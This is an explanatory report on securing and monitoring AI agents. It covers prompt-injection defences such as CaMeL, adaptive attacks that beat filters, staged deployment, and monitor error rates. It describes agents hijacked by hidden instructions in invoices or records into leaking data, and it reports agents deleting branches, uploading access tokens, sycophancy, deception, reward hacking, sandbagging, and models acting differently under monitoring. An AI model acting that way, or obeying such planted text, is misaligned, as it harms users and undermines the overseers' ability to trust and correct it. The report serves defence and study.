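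Isolation limits what a compromised tool can reach. *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents that keep data between requests, can run a tool in a temporary container, a sealed-off environment with read-only files, an unprivileged user account, a time limit and no network access. A currency converter in such a container could return a false exchange rate, but it could not send the company's contracts anywhere. The agencies also recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, so that a hijacked agent cannot hide what it did.

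Isolation is much weaker when a tool's purpose is to communicate. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a hijacked agent in a sandbox that permits email can still send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

The agencies want a person to approve in advance each action that is hard to undo, such as deleting important records. They also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Summer Yue had told her email agent to wait for her agreement, but that instruction existed only in the conversation, and the agent lost it. If the mail software had required her approval before deleting anything, it would have blocked unapproved deletions even after the agent lost the instruction.

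The person approving a payment should see the account number and where it came from. A summary written by the agent is not enough, because a hijacked agent may describe a fraudulent payment as routine.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

The controls described so far limit what a hijacked agent can do, whereas filters are meant to prevent the hijacking. A typical filter is a small model that classifies text as safe or suspicious before the agent reads it. Developers often test filters and similar defences on a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can try again with different wording.

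Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt. Their automated attacks generated a piece of text, measured how well it worked, and used the result to generate a better one. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost every attack, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

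Two of the defences changed only the prompt, one by marking the untrusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injected instructions, switching from fixed to adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Of the four filters, three failed against more than 90% of adaptive attacks and the fourth failed against 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office procedure, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block much legitimate mail.

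The automated attacks on filters had access to the filter's confidence in each decision, which real attackers often lack. But human participants with only limited information collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. That seems fair, but a filter should not be the only safeguard against a stranger's email triggering a payment.

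Models themselves have since become harder to hijack with standard attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 tests on each of five models. Without added defences, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 failed in only 1.5% of tests. But these attacks were fixed in advance. In the 2026 competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, people could adapt their attacks, and every model failed some of the time.

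### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is designed so that the text an agent reads cannot add actions to the agent's plan. It does not try to recognise hostile text. It builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a supplier's latest invoice. A privileged model sees the request and the tool descriptions, but not the invoice. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount and pays it to the supplier's registered account. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the amount. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check security rules before every tool call.

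If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the company's contracts to a stranger, the program cannot follow it because it has no step for sending email. The attacker's wording makes no difference, which is the main advantage over a filter.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the effect in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

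| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Most of the average improvement comes from two older models. The newest models left little room for improvement on these fixed attacks, so the case for using CaMeL with them depends more on its design than on these results.

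On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the share that agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs a second one can open that too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for it.

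The few attacks that still worked exposed a weakness in how agents pass information to each other. In one demonstration, a user asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A database agent retrieved the records, which contained a hidden instruction to email them to an outside address. CaMeL protected the coordinator and the database agent, but the coordinator then put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

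All three agents were secure by CaMeL's standard, but the system they formed was not. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, the same gap exists in any such hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source of data. Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents through separate channels. With this change, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. Zero successes in 949 tests is still compatible with a failure rate of about 0.3% per model on attacks like these.

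CaMeL's basic design protects the choice of actions better than the data used in them. A false amount on the invoice would still reach the payment step unless a rule stopped it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. About half succeeded against undefended agents and about a quarter against CaMeL without security rules. Adding ordinary rules barely lowered that rate. The strictest setting stopped all the attacks, but complete rules are much harder to write for real organisations than for a benchmark.

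The software that tracks untrusted data also has gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes programs in which an untrusted value decides whether the program changes another value. CaMeL can still label the second value as trusted, even though an attacker has influenced it.

### When layers fail together

The six agencies advise using several overlapping defences, so that no single failure is enough for an attack to succeed. How much this helps depends on whether the defences miss the same attacks. Suppose three defences each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, the same as with one defence.

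Even a small overlap can greatly increase the miss rate. If 1% of attacks get past all three because of a shared blind spot, and the remaining misses are independent, the combination misses about 1.07% of attacks, more than ten times as many as if all misses were independent.

An attacker will look for attacks that every defence misses. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked when several defences were combined. The 10% figure may also hold only for the attacks that a developer used to measure it. Three defences that each let through 90% of adaptive attacks would together let through about 73%, even if their failures were independent.

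Defences are less likely to fail together if they work in different ways. For example, text that gets past an email filter does not raise a payment limit, because the limit does not depend on the email's wording. The agencies also suggest having several agents jointly approve moderately risky actions, but this adds less protection than it seems to if the agents run on similar models or read the same email.

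Different controls can rely on the same source of information. If the authorisation service, the payment agent and the human approver all check account numbers against the same supplier register, someone who corrupts the register defeats all three. A control structure diagram should reveal this shared dependency, because it shows what each control relies on.

### Approval fatigue and the cost of strict limits

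Doshi and colleagues warn that human approval becomes a weaker defence with overuse, because people who receive too many requests become habituated to them. They base this on earlier security research and did not measure it in people supervising agents. CISA and its partners raise a similar concern about industrial plants, where false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and a careful check takes one minute. The checks would take five hours a day. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the approver would see a harmful one roughly every three days. After hundreds of harmless requests, few people would read the next one as carefully as the first.

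Doshi and colleagues propose asking people for approval less often. Their design divides actions into those the software always blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those a person must confirm. A procurement system could block payments to anyone outside the supplier register, require a delivery record, and allow routine payments at the contract price to an unchanged account. It would ask a person only about new accounts and unusual amounts. If that left ten requests a day, someone could spend several minutes on each.

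This depends on the software having information about what it is handling. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to label its data as private or public and as trusted or untrusted, and to declare what it can do. Somebody has to maintain those labels, and a dishonest supplier could provide false ones.

A more basic objection is that strict limits take away the reason for using an agent. People value agents because they can handle situations that nobody planned for, and a fixed plan prevents this. The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks also rules out much of the work that organisations most want to hand over. Agents completed fewer tasks under CaMeL, which is evidence that strict limits do make them less useful, though the loss was smaller for the strongest models and may continue to shrink.

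Doshi and colleagues accept less autonomy in return for guarantees, and focus on agents with a single narrow purpose because it is hard to write precise safety rules for a general-purpose agent. This trade-off looks worthwhile for procurement, because most of the work is reading invoices and matching them to orders, which an agent can do without permission to pay a new account.

The objection is stronger for open-ended work such as research on the web, where an agent has to choose its next step based on what it has just read. An agent bound to a fixed plan could not do this work. The organisation can instead let the agent read freely but deny it access to private data and to tools that spend money or change records. If the task also requires that access, the agencies advise against giving the task to an agent.

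## Staged deployment and control of changes

Staged deployment means expanding a system's users, access or autonomy step by step, as stated conditions are met. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this for agents, and advise operators to keep evaluating a system so that they know when to expand or withdraw its access. They suggest no figures for these decisions, so each organisation has to choose its own.

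### Four stages

The accountancy practice gave its assistant a new permission in one step, with no condition for taking it back. It might instead have followed a plan like this:

| Stage | What the assistant does | Evidence needed to advance | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running alongside | Drafts replies to real mail, which nobody sends | 300 drafts answering outside requests for documents, none with the wrong file or recipient | Any such mistake: fix the cause and restart the count |
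| Limited users | Drafts replies for three employees, who check each one | Two months without a wrong file or recipient | Any such mistake: return to running alongside |
| Limited actions | Sends appointment confirmations to known clients unchecked | 3,000 confirmations without a serious error, and a successful rollback drill | Any other kind of message sent unchecked: restore checks on everything |
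| Wider autonomy | Also sends routine documents to clients' registered addresses | To stay at this stage, a clean review every six months | Any misdirected file, or any untested change: return to limited actions |

By the rule of three, 300 drafts without a failure put the failure rate for such requests below about 1%, and 3,000 confirmations without a failure put the rate for confirmations below about 0.1%. The count restarts after a repair because the earlier results came from a different configuration.

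Running the assistant alongside existing work, which engineers call shadow mode, tests it on real mail without exposing anyone to its mistakes. But no client receives the drafts, so the practice cannot learn how clients would respond. Developers can get similar evidence from simulations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, with GPT-6 Astra. The model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can halve an earlier model's failures and still fail too often, so a condition for advancing should also include an absolute limit on failures.

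The same model's release is an example of limiting who has access. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went first to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow within days. OpenAI kept its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. A few days are enough to notice common failures, but probably not rare ones. The selected users may also behave differently from those who come later.

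Limiting what an AI system can do lets an organisation see real consequences while mistakes still do little harm. But confirming appointments without errors is weak evidence that the system will send documents correctly, because the context is different. The practice could therefore start the last stage with a few clients' documents.

None of this helps if an organisation ignores its own conditions when a launch date approaches. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a headline in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported the reasons given by the company's head of safety systems: the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models, and was more inclined to go beyond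 its task. Jackson approved of the decision but objected to a private company making it.

Developers can set conditions for training too. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements for their training environment. It restarted one of these larger runs on 28 August.

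### What a small release can detect

Suppose a service handles 1 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new version, which fails once in every 100,000 requests. The new version handles 10,000 requests a day, so it fails 0.1 times a day on average. The chance of at least one failure in t days is 1 − e^(−0.1t), which is about 50% after a week and 95% after about 30 days.

| Share of traffic | Expected failures a day | Time to a 50% chance of a failure | Time to a 95% chance |
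|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 7 days | 30 days |
| 10% | 1 | 17 hours | 3 days |
| 100% | 10 | 1.7 hours | 7 hours |

A small release reduces the number of failures that occur after a problem is discovered and before the organisation reacts. It does not reduce the number needed to discover the problem, since somebody has to see at least one. If diagnosis and rollback take four days, a full release produces about 40 more failures in that time, while a 1% release will probably produce none.

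If staff recognise only half of the failures, 30 days becomes 60. Subtle faults are harder still to detect because they have to stand out from ordinary complaints. Suppose users normally mark 1% of answers as bad, which is about 100 a day in the small release, and a fault raises the complaint rate to 10% for the 0.8% of requests it affects. That adds about seven complaints a day, less than the normal random variation of about ten either way. Over 30 days it adds about 216 to an expected 3,000, which would stand out only if nothing else had changed the complaint rate.

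A trial can also miss rare users. If 50 customers connect the service to an unusual archive, a trial with a random 1% of customers has about a 60% chance of including none of them. Running the trial longer does not help if the same customers stay in it. The organisation would do better to recruit some of the 50 deliberately.

Slow harms are a different problem. A one-month trial cannot reveal a dependence that takes three months to develop, however many people take part.

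### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 had been through a small trial, which made it look better. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed updates at the time. It tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into one model. Before launch, it evaluated that model with automated tests, safety checks, conversations with expert testers, and an A/B test, which compares how small groups of users respond to different versions.

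One of the adjustments added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

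Before OpenAI released the model, the automated tests generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but had not explicitly asked the testers to look for it and had no deployment test that measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to launch, a decision it later said was wrong.

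The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems.

A bigger trial would probably not have prevented the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Users in the A/B test had already seen the sycophancy, and the company counted their approval in the update's favour. A longer trial might have helped if it had measured something other than approval. In a passage Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The number of users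 made the mistake more serious. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts weekly users at 500 million, so even a 1% trial would have involved 5 million people.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an opt-in trial for users willing to give direct feedback. A less disruptive rule is to run a short, targeted test whenever a worry is unexplained, because little would ever ship if every vague worry blocked a launch. Here, somebody could have tested the impression that the model was "slightly off" by counting how often it endorsed a plainly bad plan.

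### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

Test results apply to the configuration tested. After a change to the model, a prompt, a tool, a permission or a data source, the old results are evidence about the new system only if the change does not affect the behaviour tested. The same limit applies to the infrastructure that runs the model, as in Anthropic's account of its August and September 2025 failures. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, through its own service and those of Amazon and Google, so one model version can run in several configurations.

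The routing fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in up to 1 million tokens at once. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers sent many more requests there, leading to the 16% peak two days later. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests usually went there too, and some users were badly affected even where the average was low. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, while on Amazon's service the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests never exceeded 0.18%.

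On 25 August Anthropic introduced a misconfiguration on the Google AI chips (TPUs) it was using. The misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so someone writing in English might find a Thai word in the answer.

In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for an error that sometimes dropped the most probable next token. They removed it in late August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. They did not know that the workaround had also been masking a deeper compiler bug, which gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the bug's behaviour.

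Anthropic already released changes to small "canary" groups first. Its evaluations did not detect the failures, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change to server traffic. A canary group making 10,000 requests a day over the same routes would have included about 80 misrouted ones, so recognising the failures was harder than collecting enough of them.

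Anthropic rolled back the TPU misconfiguration on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. The routing fix reached all of Anthropic's own platforms and Google's by 16 September, and Amazon's later. Anthropic also reversed the change that had exposed the compiler bug, for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September. It began developing more sensitive tests and promised to run quality checks continuously on the live service. Insisting on a fixed model version would not have protected a customer, because the model itself had not changed.

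### The Claude Code changes of 2026

The next spring, Anthropic had similar trouble with the software around the model. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a third change, in addition to the word limit and idle-session bug discussed earlier. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long periods of thinking could make the program appear frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits. Users disliked the trade-off, most never changed the setting back, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

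The idle-session bug lasted from 26 March to 10 April. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and employees' own use of the product. An unrelated internal experiment made it hard to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. When Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code, with access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

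Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Outside evidence helped establish that something had happened. InfoQ describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, in which she found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Not all of her claims appear in Anthropic's account, but the symptoms she reported closely match those Anthropic described.

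Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public version of Claude Code, and it runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the product's system prompt. If a change might make the product less intelligent, Anthropic also releases it gradually and adds a "soak period", a wait during which problems can surface before more users receive it.

### A procedure for changes

To compare a system before and after a change, an operator needs a record of exactly what was running. Versioning gives each configuration its own identifier. If the accountancy practice stored that identifier with every message its assistant sent, it could tell which messages came after the new permission. It should also record why each workaround exists, so nobody removes one on a mistaken assumption.

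Repeating every test after every correction to a spelling mistake would be too slow, so the procedure should name the changes that trigger re-testing and the tests they trigger. Size is a poor guide to which changes matter, as Anthropic's two-sentence word limit showed. A reasonable list for an agent might be:

| Change | Why earlier results may not hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version or fine-tuning | Any behaviour may differ, including refusals | All tests, then a limited release |
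| Instructions | One line can affect every answer | A broad set of tests, with and without the line |
| Tool or tool version | Its output enters the prompt, and it may allow new actions | Hostile and faulty tool outputs, and each new action |
| Permission | A formerly harmless mistake may now do damage | Scenarios that combine it with existing permissions |
| Data source | Strangers may be able to write to it | Hidden instructions, false data and access limits |
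| Hosting, hardware or compression | The model may give different outputs | A fixed set of prompts, compared with earlier results |

Releasing several changes at once makes a later failure harder to trace. An operator can release them separately, but still has to test them together, since changes that are harmless alone may cause problems in combination.

The six agencies recommend having a way to return an agent to a version known to behave well. An operator should rehearse this in advance and measure how long it takes. The supplier must still offer the old model, and the old instructions must still work with the current tools. Returning to an old version does not undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a file. Any notes the faulty version saved in memory may also continue to influence the restored one. If the old version has a known security hole, switching off one of the agent's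 permissions may be safer than restoring that version.

Integrators that use a hosted model also depend on its supplier to tell them about changes. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. A contract could require advance notice of changes to the model or its hosting, and a period in which the old and new versions are both available. Suppliers will sometimes have to make urgent security fixes without warning, and may not realise that a routine server change affects quality. Integrators can therefore also run a small, fixed set of tests every day, whether or not the supplier has announced a change.

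### A proposal for formal deployment states

Some of these decisions could follow from a formal status visible to everyone involved. Alsayed (2026) proposed five such statuses in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*. A "Deployable" system continues under normal monitoring, while a "Restricted" one runs with limits and closer oversight. "Reassessment Required" starts a review, "Escalated Governance" brings stronger intervention and restrictions, and "Blocked Deployment" stops the system until it is stable.

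A score from 0 to 1 helps people choose the state:

score = α(1 − FDI) + β(1 − ΔFPR) + γ(1 − ΔFNR) + δ(1 − TSZ)

FDI measures how much fairness metrics disagree about the same model. ΔFPR and ΔFNR are the gaps between demographic groups in false positive and false negative rates. TSZ is how quickly FDI changes with the threshold at which the system declares a match. The four weights add up to 1, and Alsayed set them by judgment.

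The only experiment compared three versions of a facial recognition model on one dataset, FairFace:

| Version | Accuracy | Gap in false negatives | Score | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 69.4 points | 0.48 | Escalated Governance |
| Balanced training batches | 79.9% | 42.4 points | 0.71 | Restricted |
| Focal loss, which emphasises hard examples | 75.1% | 70.1 points | 0.52 | Reassessment Required |

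The focal-loss version was less accurate than the original and had a slightly wider gap in false negatives. It still received a better state because its fairness measures conflicted less and its results were less sensitive to the threshold. The scores also do not fit the formula. Alsayed does not report the weights, but any non-negative weights that give the balanced version 0.71 would give the original at least about 0.54, and its reported score is 0.48.

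The study uses healthcare only as a setting for discussion, and Alsayed, who is affiliated with an AI assurance firm, did not use the states to control a live system. Tying a named state to permitted actions could still suit an agent, but an integrator would need different inputs, because none of the study's four would have detected the sycophancy in GPT-4o or a tax file sent to a stranger.

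## Monitoring systems in use

A condition for taking back a permission is useful only if somebody notices when the system meets it. Monitoring means collecting and checking information about a system while people use it. The UK AI Security Institute explains in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitors of agents look for mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies so that people or automatic safeguards can step in. It adds that many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

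### What practitioners told NIST

The broadest survey of the practical difficulties is the one by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by 33, 26 and 157 people from government, companies, universities and civil society, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted the results into six categories:

| Category | What it checks | A difficulty that came up |
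|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few correct answers to compare outputs with |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across infrastructure |
| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | Mostly unhappy users answer pop-up surveys |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Models may behave differently under monitoring |
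| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Rules change, and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | A harm spread over thousands may not show in any single case |

Other problems affected every category. One participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another did not know what to do about an anomaly. Suppliers add AI features faster than their customers can work out how to monitor them. Some employers do not know which AI tools their staff use, because staff use personal accounts. Participants also worried that organisations would measure whatever was easiest to collect.

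The survey identifies and documents problems, which NIST's announcement, *New Report*, describes as the main contribution, but it does not test solutions. It also cannot show how common each problem is, because the comments come from notes of what participants chose to raise. The paper search ended in June 2025, before many of today's agents existed, but none of the problems in the table has obviously gone away.

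### One action through a monitoring system

Suppose the accountancy practice had been monitoring its assistant when the stranger asked for a client's tax file. Before the reply left, the software around the model could have recorded this:

| Item | Entry | What it lets a reviewer work out |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Number 14: outside mail on, sending on | Whether the trouble began with a change |
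| Inputs and their sources | Message from an unknown outside address; file from the shared folder | Whose text led to the action |
| Tool call | Send email, with recipient and attachment | What the assistant tried to do |
| Permission | The setting that allows unchecked replies | Why the software allowed it |
| Result | Held, sent or failed | Whether any harm has happened yet |

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend keeping a similar record for every action an agent takes, and adding any signs of uncertainty when the model generated the action. The paper is a perspective piece without experiments, but the reasons for keeping such a record are fairly clear. The sources are the easiest item to lose, because the software has to note where each piece of the prompt came from before joining the pieces.

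The monitoring system can then examine the action in several ways. The simplest is to apply a fixed rule, such as holding any client file addressed to someone not listed in that client's record. This rule would have stopped the leak. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, and some harmful actions differ from useful ones only in what the user wanted. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes a case in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, and another in which an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A rule against deleting branches would have prevented the first, but it would also have blocked the deletions that engineers had asked for.

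A behavioural baseline is a record of what the system normally does. If the assistant sends about two tax files a week, always to addresses it has used before, a file sent to a new address stands out even if nobody wrote a rule about it. Unusual actions are often harmless, though, and a baseline can also miss harmful ones. If the assistant was already misdirecting files when the practice began measuring, those mistakes are part of the baseline, and similar ones may not stand out.

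A model-based classifier checks whether the proposed action, in context, fits the user's request. It handles cases that rules and baselines cannot, but because it is also a model, a hostile email in that context may manipulate it too.

Kasneci and Kasneci argue that monitors should assess whole sequences of actions. Reading an email, opening a client's folder and attaching a file are each routine for this assistant. They become dangerous only when a stranger's message prompts all three.

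Some monitors also read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor this way. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) links the trend to improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Operators who rely on these monitors should therefore retest them with each new model.

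If one of these checks raises an alert, the best reviewer is probably the accountant who handles that client, because a security contractor would not know whether the sender was the client's new bookkeeper. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review is a formality when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to overrule the system. The accountant should be able to switch off the assistant's permission to send without asking anyone.

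The timing of a review matters as much as the reviewer's authority to act. If the assistant sends an email every minute and the review takes half an hour, it may send another 30 emails before the review ends. The software could hold a single doubtful message and, after a more serious alert, suspend all sending until somebody has reviewed the alert. The practice could then decide whether to roll back the configuration.

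In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier decides whether the agent may carry out an action without asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

### Why most alerts are false

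Suppose a company's agents carry out 1 million actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. The company has a detector that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 1,100 is true. At a minute per alert, reviewing them all would take 167 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts without a break. If every alert paused the agents, they would stop about every nine seconds.

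The share of alerts that are true is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

where b is the base rate (the share of actions that are harmful), s is the share of harmful actions the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless actions it flags. When harm is rare, f matters much more than s. Raising s from 90% to 100% would add one true alert a day, while halving f would remove 5,000 false ones. For half of all alerts to be true, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%.

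Few detectors are that precise, so the company needs another way to reduce the work. It could have a slower, more thorough model check every alert from the first detector. Suppose the second model confirms 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

The company can also weight its reviews by risk. Suppose 5% of actions send data outside the company, delete something, spend money or change permissions, and these include 8 of the 10 harmful actions. People could then review every alert about those actions and a random 2% of the other alerts.

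| What people review | Alerts a day | True alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 10,009 | 9.0 |
| Alerts that the second check confirms | 508 | 8.1 |
| All high-risk alerts and 2% of the rest | 697 | 7.2 |
| The same, after the second check | 41 | 6.5 |

With both measures, one person could spend ten minutes on each alert. The company nominally loses 2.5 true alerts a day, but the actual loss may be smaller because approval fatigue would cause people to miss some of the true alerts in a longer list.

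As with layered defences, these figures assume that the two checks make independent mistakes. If both flag the same harmless actions, the second will remove fewer false alerts than expected from its test results. It is more likely to help if it has information the first lacked, such as the user's original request.

The 2% sample is meant to measure how many true alerts the company is ignoring. It does almost nothing to catch harm, since it would contain a true alert only about once a month. Each true alert in the sample represents about 50 true alerts among the low-risk alerts that the second check confirmed, so if the sample starts producing one a week, the company has misjudged which actions are risky.

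None of this reveals the one harmful action a day that the detector misses. If people reviewed 1,000 random unflagged actions every day, they would find one about every 990 days. A quicker way to estimate the miss rate is to test the detector on harmful actions the company already knows about. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, alongside audits of current traffic and red-teaming.

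### How monitors have performed

Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier in auto mode, which gu-log (2026) summarises. It has two stages, and the effect of adding the second resembles the example above:

| Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real "overeager" actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

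If ten of a million daily actions were harmful, the second stage would remove about 81,000 false alarms a day and miss roughly one more harmful action. That looks worthwhile for a coding tool, where users would soon switch off a check that interrupted one action in twelve. However, the 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on nine misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

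A separate test, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave much worse results. It used 128 scenarios based on four maintenance tasks, such as restarting a service or cleaning up old files, and varied how specific the instruction was, how much the action could affect and how risky it was. Claude Code took 253 actions. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 it should have blocked (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones (19.8%).

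Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the last tier of checks. The published rates imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached it, so a better classifier there would not have caught them. Among the actions that did reach it, the miss rate was still 70.3%. The overall miss rate of 81% is a poor estimate for everyday use, because the scenarios deliberately concentrated on difficult cases and another model labelled the actions, with some human verification. But an operator planning to let an agent do this kind of maintenance would learn more from it than from the 17% figure.

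In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its paid plans. It reported that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure it tested, including in a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers. It compared auto mode with an average user clicking through approval requests. This is a fair standard for deciding whether to replace those requests, but a low one if users approve most of them without reading.

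OpenAI has reported on a monitor for the coding agents that its own staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them tests by OpenAI's red teams, triggered alerts of moderate severity. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. The monitor examined actions after they happened, though OpenAI hoped a faster version could eventually check them beforehand.

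The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and others that they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison does not show how often the monitor misses well-hidden misbehaviour. The absence of top-level alerts has the same limitation. With tens of millions of sessions, the rule of three puts a very low upper limit on the rate of such alerts, but this limits the rate of the misbehaviour itself only if the monitor would have detected it.

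Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested models as auditors of agents' logs after the event. Most of the logs came from benchmark tasks, and human reviewers had already labelled the misbehaviour in them. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking, in which an agent cheats at its task, and about 80% of sandbagging, in which it hides its ability. In most of the sandbagging cases, the model had been told to sandbag.

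OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce that ratio only if about 3% to 4% of the logs contained misbehaviour. In a company where 10 in a million daily actions are harmful, the same rate would produce 50,000 false alarms a day.

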